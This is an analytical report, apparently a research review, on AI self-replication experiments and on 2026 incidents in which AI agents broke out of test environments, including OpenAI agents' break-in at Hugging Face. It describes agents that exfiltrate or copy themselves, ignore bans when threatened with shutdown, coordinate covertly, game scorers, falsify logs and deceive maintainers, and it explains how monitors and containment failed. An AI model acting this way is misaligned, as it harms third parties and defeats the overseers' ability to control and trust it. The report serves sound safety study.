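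The copies could make further copies, but less often. For Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% on the first machine, 9% on the second and 6% on the third, again without refusals. Together, these rates imply about a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through all three with a single attempt at each. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to three others, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after one instruction and with no further human help. Air and colleagues contrast the speed of copying with the ten days a typical company takes to detect an intruder.

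However, Palisade ran that demonstration on its own machines and set the route between them in advance. Each target had a single, simple weakness, the expensive chips that the model needed, and none of the layered defences that a real company would have. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding machines on the open internet that have both suitable chips and a weakness the model can exploit, but they did not test this.

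Outside experts stressed that the targets were easy and the instructions explicit. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, told Live Science that the result was "more a worm with a planner attached, not consciousness scaling". Air and colleagues do not mention consciousness. They concede that the targets were weak, but reply that hacking ability is advancing anyway and that their main contribution is to show what happens after a break-in. This is a fair defence of the copying results, but the chance of success against a defended company remains unknown, and the 81% is not an estimate of it.

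### Copying to keep a service running

Zhang and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested what agents do when nobody has told them to replicate. They put each agent in charge of an online service that included the agent itself, and told it to keep the service available. An automated process then kept shutting down running instances of the service to free up resources. The researchers told the agent to take "appropriate measures" and did not mention copying.

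*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 21 models, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately. Eighteen of them launched at least one extra instance in at least one of their ten trials. Only seven ever moved the service out of reach of the shutdowns, which the researchers considered the correct response. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in seven of its ten trials, more than any other model. Many of the others kept adding instances where the process was removing them.

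Eleven of the 21 models also created more copies than the task required, at least some of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest overuse count, 90 across its ten trials, although it solved the problem in only two of them. Liu and colleagues call this combination of aggressive and ineffective behaviour particularly dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half of the agents show "a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication". That is strong wording for what happened. A human engineer would normally rescue a shrinking service the same way, by starting more instances. The agents had permission to manage the cluster of machines on which the service ran, and all the copies stayed within that cluster.

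The researchers reached the Claude, GPT and Gemini models over the internet, so a new "replica" contained the agent's software but not the model, which kept running on its developer's machines. Zhang and colleagues' own definition of self-replication requires copying the weights, so none of these models met it.

The tests are more convincing on how much behaviour depends on the situation. In a related experiment, the agents faced a surge of customers instead of a string of shutdowns. Claude Sonnet 4 never made too many copies, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B did so every time. Under threat of termination, the order reversed, with Claude Sonnet 4 making too many copies in 90% of trials and Qwen2.5-72B in none.

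Zhang and colleagues also tried forbidding the agents to use the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini had copied itself in nine trials out of ten, and under the ban it did so in two. When the researchers added that it would be shut down and replaced if it failed, the number rose to three. They see in this a concerning tendency to ignore constraints "when self-preservation is at stake". A difference of one trial in ten is very little to base that on, even though two of the three trials now involved surplus copies and neither of the earlier two had. (Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying altogether under the ban, with or without the threat.)

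All of these models date from 2024 to mid-2025. Liu and colleagues tested newer models, such as GPT-5.2, for other dangers but did not report termination results for them.

### Small models on cheap devices

Palisade's agents needed machines with data-centre chips. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman asked whether AI systems could self-replicate without such chips. They combined several experiments to answer this, but no single experiment shows a small model spreading by itself across household devices.

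*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, but together they could run it. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that they produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that rate, a reply of a thousand tokens takes about 43 minutes, and an agent may need a great many replies to finish a task.

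Another experiment tested whether small models could set up a working AI model on unfamiliar hardware. One with 9 billion parameters succeeded on eight of nine types. The first generation of small models completed the setup 45% of the time. Later generations, which could read notes left by their predecessors, reached as much as 84%, as Nolan reports. A population of replicating models might therefore get better at replicating without any change to the models' weights.

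In the last experiment, the researchers created eight simulated devices, placed an agent on one, and told it to reach the others and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four out of five trials. Stronger models could also complete the whole replication process. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could not, although they managed many of the individual steps.

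Zhou and Freeman's threshold of 30 billion parameters applies to their own test and is not a general limit on what small models can do. In Palisade's test, which set a different task, a model with 27 billion parameters was able to break into a server and copy itself there. It failed in two runs out of three, even though it had a powerful machine to work with at each stage.

Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic had removed some security steps from its tests. Gregory Kurtzer, the chief executive of the software company CIQ, was more critical, objecting that Anthropic's own testing software had launched the agents, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Nolan quotes Kurtzer as saying that the experiment was "engineered to succeed", and Kurtzer argued that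 it still did not support its headline.

Kurtzer is right about the design and that nobody has demonstrated a small replicator. Anthropic's researchers admit this. Saxton quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", and in their headline they say only that AI models "may be capable" of this. They treat the results as an upper bound because of the missing passwords. The experiments do show the parts separately, with one model small enough to run on cheap devices and a larger one able to spread between simulated devices.

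Saxton ran a much smaller experiment at home, using a model with one billion parameters on the cheap computer that controls the house lights. The model was given a list of three devices it was allowed to operate, but it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. The result illustrates how unreliable the very smallest models still are, though the experiment did not test replication.

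Zhou and Freeman project that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026, and that small replicators may be possible soon after. As of early December, the projection could still come true, but a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer would have to spread about as reliably as GLM-5.2 did, and none did in the October results. Palisade's results are consistent with the trend. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters never copied itself, while its successor of the same size did so in 13% of runs. Even if the projection comes true, it applies only to a simplified test with unlocked devices.

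### Ability under instruction, behaviour without it

Researchers at Palisade and Anthropic told their agents to spread, and RepliBench gave models tasks to complete, so none of the three tests can show how often a model would try to replicate without being asked. Air and colleagues state that they measured capability.

The evidence about whether models tend to copy themselves comes mostly from staged dilemmas. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took the opportunity to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. In another 2024 study, models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that a new model would replace them. The Shanghai tests used a milder version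 of this setup, with an ordinary work task instead of a threat to the model's values.

Researchers interpret these results differently. AISI suggested in 2025 that a lack of ability, more than a lack of motive, may keep models from replicating in the real world. Air and colleagues are more cautious. They think current systems may lack any lasting motivation to replicate, since specific triggers usually produce the behaviour and AISI saw no spontaneous attempts. The control condition supports them, because a model that copies its weights in only one of 200 trials unless it is presented with a dilemma does not seem to be trying to escape. But developers run their models so many times that some runs will resemble the dilemma by accident. METR's rogue agents would also need a motive that lasted for months, and none of these experiments ran long enough to detect one.

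In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. They asked whether each study measured what it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. Three members of the team rated each study independently and settled differences by majority vote. The team classed six of the properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation, as "weakly plausible". They classed autonomous replication as "speculative", because only two studies addressed it and their findings conflicted.

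These labels describe the quality of the evidence and are not probabilities. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which excludes the models behind Palisade's highest scores and all the models in Anthropic's experiments. Those results would strengthen the evidence that AI systems can complete the process from end to end, but they would do little to change Uuk and colleagues' finding that no study gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in the real world.

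That weakness may be permanent, because the most realistic test would be to release an agent onto other people's computers and see whether the owners could remove it, which no responsible researcher would do. Uuk and colleagues therefore warn against treating the lack of realistic evidence as a sign that AI systems can't self-replicate.

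## What happened when AI agents left their test environments in 2026?

In 2026, agents from at least four AI companies got into the computers of organisations unconnected to the tests the agents were taking. Nobody had planned this, and the agents were not trying to replicate. In the largest case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face in order to pass a test. These incidents were breakouts and break-ins, and none of the companies involved has reported an escape.

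### From a missing file to a break-in

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, it began with tasks that agents could not complete. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from documents that it could not open because it had no internet access. It tried to get online through a shared internal service that supplied many agents with software packages. The attempt failed but left a file on the service. On 12 May, an agent that needed a different missing file deliberately left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own, which turned the service into a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

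By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the same service, partly by using information from the board. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access at about that time. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the service while taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and the message board, and advised that there was no need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic caused the service to fail. OpenAI then took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July.

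On 8 July, agents got back onto the internet through another unknown flaw and set up a new message board. Most of them ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was running. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login details that someone had exposed online, and shared them. On 11 July, agents ran their own commands on one of Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Altogether they ran commands on 41 servers and took some private data and four private collections of source code. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

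Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company had detected it largely with its own AI. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's research network, where agents had already gained administrator rights. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July, after it found stolen login details that Hugging Face recognised from its own investigation. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models were responsible and called the incident "unprecedented".

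Eleven days had passed since the agents got back online. OpenAI writes that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI's staff had already seen signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand that agents were organising through a message board. Better monitoring helps only if the people who receive the alerts understand them and are willing to stop a test. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

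### What the agents were after

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour. They read messages, records of the agents' actions and the reasoning the models write out before acting. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found the new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to the public.

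To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, by attacking a program through one particular weakness. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automatic scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had got its flag any other way. They then spent most of their effort trying to fool this scorer, and turned to Hugging Face to look for information about how it worked.

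They were mistaken. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had got its flag, so the agents could have cheated and passed by submitting the flags they had calculated, without attacking Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Agents could have more than one motive: 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their fellow agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check this sorting closely, but it differs from OpenAI's statement of 21 July that the models wanted the test's solutions. Stealing solutions lets an agent cheat on one task, whereas many of these agents wanted a way to corrupt the grading of every task.

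One agent with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often delegated parts of them. Other agents ruined their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. One that still had most of its budget left was reluctant, but eventually reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

The agents often recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% joined in. But one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulation. Across about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of these agents did so.

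Agents also falsified records. At least 96 transcripts contain false entries about which commands an agent had run, though all those the investigators found were small and obvious trials. Judging by their reasoning, the agents meant to deceive the automatic scorer, and attempts to deceive people were rare and weak. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the false entries in transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless its graders and monitors use different records.

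### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI traces much of this behaviour to training that rewarded cheating. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a good score. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program that it was not supposed to see. It gained access to the original, copied it exactly and received the reward. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that this kind of cheating had become more common as training went on, as had attempts to get into parts of the computer system that the agents were not supposed to use.

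Impossible tasks then gave the agents a reason to look for a way around them. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent to do, the more likely it was to end up on the board.

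Agents also picked up goals from each other. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they generalised this to unapproved channels. An agent that went to the board for help with its own task could end up working on another agent's plan. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

This explanation is plausible, and the 93% figure is good evidence for the part about impossible tasks. But OpenAI also calls the incident an outlier that took "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is hard to accept given its own chronology. The first note came from an agent looking for a protein database, in a training task unrelated to ExploitGym. Unauthorised communication between agents also became more serious as training went on. And OpenAI admits that in training runs this large, it is difficult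 to ensure every task can be solved as intended.

After the incident, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments on models with the instructions and software of its commercial products. With this setup, the models' tendency to attack off-limits systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold, which suggests that customers face much less of this behaviour. The setup doesn't help as much inside the company, because developers deliberately remove protections when they want to measure how dangerous a model could be. In this incident, they had removed protections from an experimental model more capable than the ones on sale.

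### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. This scope left out the first message boards in May and the agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's own network after 13 July. It also left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, how good OpenAI's safeguards were, whether there had been similar incidents, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The researchers could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the researchers write that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it.

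Wijk and colleagues also had far more material than three people could read, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages. They found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

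METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions.

One critic objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for having an independent investigation. The critic wanted outsiders to have the same kind of access as American transport accident investigators, required by law if necessary.

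The terms did not stop the researchers from contradicting OpenAI about the agents' main motive, and OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. The criticism of the terms' scope is stronger, because they excluded questions such as whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Other outsiders soon found signs that it was. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a public list of such incidents, links to two reports that independent researchers published in September. One describes OpenAI agents that spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. The other describes an attack by OpenAI agents in May on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI had not disclosed the attack. The Wikimedia Foundation then searched its own sites and found edits and heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents.

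### Break-ins through an open door

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs, about one in 23,500, in which Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by then, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

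Unlike OpenAI's agents, the Claude models did not have to break out of their test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing company, had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and at least at first, they mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and in all four runs it continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 real computers downloaded and ran. It had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year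 as 2026. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic says newer models may behave better than older ones, but warns against concluding much from three cases.

In early August, Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had broken into another company's systems after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed the company's internal systems. Irregular said that this was the same fault Anthropic had already disclosed and that it involved no "sandbox escape", Shepparton News reported.

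Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during testing by Irregular, and stopped each time after determining that the company was real. Google knew by July but did not think the break-ins warranted public disclosure, so it confirmed them only in September, after a newspaper asked. One of OpenAI's smaller incidents also came from Irregular's testing. Incidents at four companies therefore involved Irregular, so they are partly evidence about how one contractor set up its tests, and not four independent warnings about AI models.

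The UK's AISI also had an incident from 25 to 28 July, a few days after OpenAI's admission. It had given its agents internet access on purpose and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project, which it apparently took to be part of the challenge. It created a second account to vouch for the code and sent deceptive emails to the project's maintainers. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no harm from it.

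A false belief about the target may not fully explain this behaviour. AISI writes in its incident report, quoted by Willison, that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. But when someone warned publicly that the code contained malware, the agent denied it. It then planned to delay a supporting comment from its second account by a few minutes so that it would look independent. Anthropic had judged its own three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That judgement may hold for the model that stopped, but the deception in AISI's test makes it harder to believe of Mythos 5.

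Willison's list includes some incidents that aren't alarming. In October, the New York Times reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and nobody processed them.

### Small rogue deployments

METR had warned of trouble inside AI companies before any of this became public. Its review of agents at four leading developers, published a week after the first note appeared on OpenAI's message board, found that they could probably start a minimal rogue deployment but not defend it against an active investigation. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. About 25 of the 44 incidents that METR analysed involved deception, and five of those involved actions that could have fooled a user even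 on closer review. In one case from Anthropic's documentation, an agent cheated and then widened the margin of error on its result to make it "look plausible" to a human reviewer. OpenAI's agents seldom tried to fool people in July, possibly because they expected a machine to grade them, so their behaviour may not be typical of AI agents.

The Hugging Face attack was not quite a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started all the agents, even if it did not know what they were doing. The events on OpenAI's network came closer to one. On 20 July, its staff shut down six containers (isolated environments for running programs) and removed 22 administrator accounts, all of which agents had created. OpenAI does not report that any of the containers held a copy of a model.

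What happened also fits METR's prediction that an investigation would defeat a rogue deployment. OpenAI stopped the tests within about a day of connecting its agents to the attack. Tracking down the model took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything that used this family of models and locked away the weights, but on 29 July it found one more version still in use. OpenAI owned the machines, had started the model itself and faced no resistance from it. A company searching for copies that an agent had hidden would have none of these advantages.

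### How close this came to an escape

None of these accounts reports that a model's weights left its developer's control or that a copy survived elsewhere. Anthropic says that Claude did not exfiltrate itself or deliberately try to escape. OpenAI's report describes the theft of login details, data and source code, but not weights. The agents ran small programs on Hugging Face's servers, but these only carried out instructions from the model, which stayed at OpenAI.

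Security professionals tend to emphasise the ordinary failures. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, called the attack "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argued that the outcome still depends on long-established security practices. Hamiel (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, urged people in the field to keep the attack in perspective. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious. Hugging Face's team thought a human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses, though more slowly.

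Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, is much more worried. Writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* likewise complains that few people seem ready to face the implications. (Its columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

These views conflict less than they seem to. McKerchar is describing how the agents got in, while a warning shot signals later danger, so Cotra's fear is mostly about future incidents. This incident supports some of that fear, because the agents showed abilities that would be useful in an escape. They found flaws that nobody knew about, organised themselves without permission, and kept going when they recognised that they were out of bounds. OpenAI's response shows that a developer can overlook such activity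 for weeks.

There is much less evidence that escape was the agents' goal. They were trying to pass a test, and nothing in their published reasoning suggests a plan to keep running afterwards. Some knowingly ended their own runs to help the others, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process probably killed them. No copies took over, and the attack faded before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. It is unknown whether agents like these would copy their weights if a task seemed to require it. The investigators could not look into how much further the agents would go, because that was outside the questions agreed for the investigation.

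Information did survive. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found access keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator rights. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, sees the two halves of a computer worm in the message boards: a message that changes what an agent does, and an agent that carries the message to the next one. If such a message spread by email or chat among agents belonging to thousands of different people, no weights would have to move, and no single company could stop it by switching off its own model.

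## How do AI companies' own safety rules treat the risk?

Leading AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, documents that state which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. The companies began doing so voluntarily, but some laws now require it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind named self-replication in their first frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI no longer treat self-replication alone as a reason to strengthen safeguards.

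### A promise with a condition attached

In a typical framework, the company defines a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon, and tests its models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company promises to have certain safeguards in place before releasing the model or, in the worst cases, before developing it further. For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, let the company deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the required safeguards were ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features these documents share, including conditions for halting development and procedures for changing the policy.

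Anthropic's first framework, published in September 2023, required a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for a model capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability Kinniment and colleagues had tested for. OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023, placed a model that could survive and replicate with minimal human instruction at its highest risk level, "critical". Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 set a threshold for models that could acquire resources by themselves and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware.

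### Where replication stands now

Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* reports that Anthropic removed self-replication from its highest triggers and OpenAI reclassified it as a research topic. According to the article, both changes came in the same twelve months that Claude models improved from 6% to 81% in Palisade's test. It concludes that the companies loosened their safeguards as AI capabilities increased.

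Both changes happened, but mostly before the twelve months in question. In October 2024, Anthropic demoted replication from a threshold to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing and faster preparation of safeguards but would not automatically require ASL-3. OpenAI made its change on 15 April 2025. Claude Opus 4, the model that scored 6%, came out in May 2025. Only Anthropic's complete rewrite of its policy in February 2026 falls within the twelve months.

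Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has no replication threshold. The closest entry concerns systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets" and could plausibly commit sabotage that permanently makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. This could cover a model that worked against Anthropic from the inside, perhaps as a first step towards escaping, but not a small model spreading across household devices, because nobody relies on such a model.

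Anthropic explains the 2024 demotion in the policy's changelog. It first included replication to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and later decided that the ability, "at the levels we initially considered", did not call for ASL-3. That is a reason to set a higher threshold, but no later version of the policy does so.

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) separates Tracked Categories, which have thresholds and required safeguards, from Research Categories, which OpenAI only studies. Replication is a Research Category. OpenAI defines it as the ability to "survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources" so that the model can keep itself running and grow, and also to commit crimes that together cause severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Copies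 that nobody could eradicate but that did only modest harm would therefore not meet the definition.

The definition also excludes replication that relies on abilities from a Tracked Category. The agents in Palisade's test spread by hacking, so OpenAI would assess that ability under cybersecurity, where thresholds do have consequences. If a model could replicate without abilities from a Tracked Category, OpenAI's listed response is to "Convert Autonomous Replication and Adaptation to a Tracked Category", after which it would still have to decide on thresholds and safeguards. Live in the Future is therefore roughly right that demonstrating the ability would not, by itself, stop a release.

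OpenAI's stated reason is that the threat models for replication were "not yet sufficiently mature". To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Doubting that replication could be measured was reasonable in early 2025 but is less so now, because RepliBench appeared the same month as the framework and Palisade has since tested the whole replication process.

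Live in the Future blames incentives, because the skills that let a model replicate also make it worth selling. The dates count against the claim that the companies relaxed their rules as test results got worse. But Anthropic revised its policy twice in the nine weeks after Palisade published its results on 7 May 2026, and neither revision restored a replication threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review of version 2, objects more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not say how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The same critic welcomed the framework's new attention to misaligned models used inside the company.

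A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, does include something close to replication. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It sorts loss-of-control risk into three tiers, and one example in the top tier is a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", except where they concern AI self-improvement.

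Google DeepMind dropped its replication threshold in February 2025 and added levels for models whose reasoning and stealth might let them undermine human control. In its next major revision, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest handling, and said it also applies safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. In April 2026, it added a new type of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas.

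### Pauses and new controls after July 2026

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models on its research machines wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then checked each type of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

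OpenAI had not been monitoring the model behind most of the attack. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Under the new rules, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires this monitoring during all reinforcement learning and all tests that involve tools. It estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

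OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, the staff on call had investigated an alarm and advised against stopping. The new default is better, but it still depends on staff recognising a real danger.

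The framework itself led to a separate pause. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the attack, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

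For a model at this level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI continued some of Astra's training and testing under its new security requirements and paused much of the rest. This is consistent with the framework if the new requirements count as the specified safeguards, but OpenAI decides whether they do. OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. On 18 August the update was still only planned, and the Critical rating came two weeks later.

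OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, reports that frontier training had resumed in offline environments after the company used its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the new barriers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, and staff can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Such a switch works only while the model is running on OpenAI's machines, so it could end a breakout but could not stop a model that had escaped to other machines.

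It is less clear who inside OpenAI is responsible for the framework. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

Anthropic made its main public reassessment in its August 2026 Risk Report, which raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic promises such reports every three to six months. Its policy requires no particular safeguard at either rating, so the change informs the public without obliging the company to act.

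### Outsiders inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to have much less access. METR has said that it did its early evaluations under non-disclosure agreements and without the access that a proper evaluation needs. In 2025, Anthropic let METR see unpublished internal documents and interview key employees to review one of Anthropic's risk reports. According to 80,000 Hours, the researcher David Rein worked inside Anthropic for METR's study of rogue deployments and looked for weaknesses that a model could exploit.

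In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they inspect. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each works within an agreed scope, and that limit may matter more than the redactions, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation.

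METR's staff have access to Anthropic much like the access bank examiners have to a bank, but they lack the examiners' authority. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices. METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company agreed to have them, and they can publish what they find but can't order changes.

Anthropic's policy separately provides for outside review of its Risk Reports. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and they comment publicly on whether the redactions in the published version are reasonable. But a review is required only if both the report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the published version is so heavily redacted that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, can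 also request a review. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and the trust must approve them.

### What a voluntary rule can do

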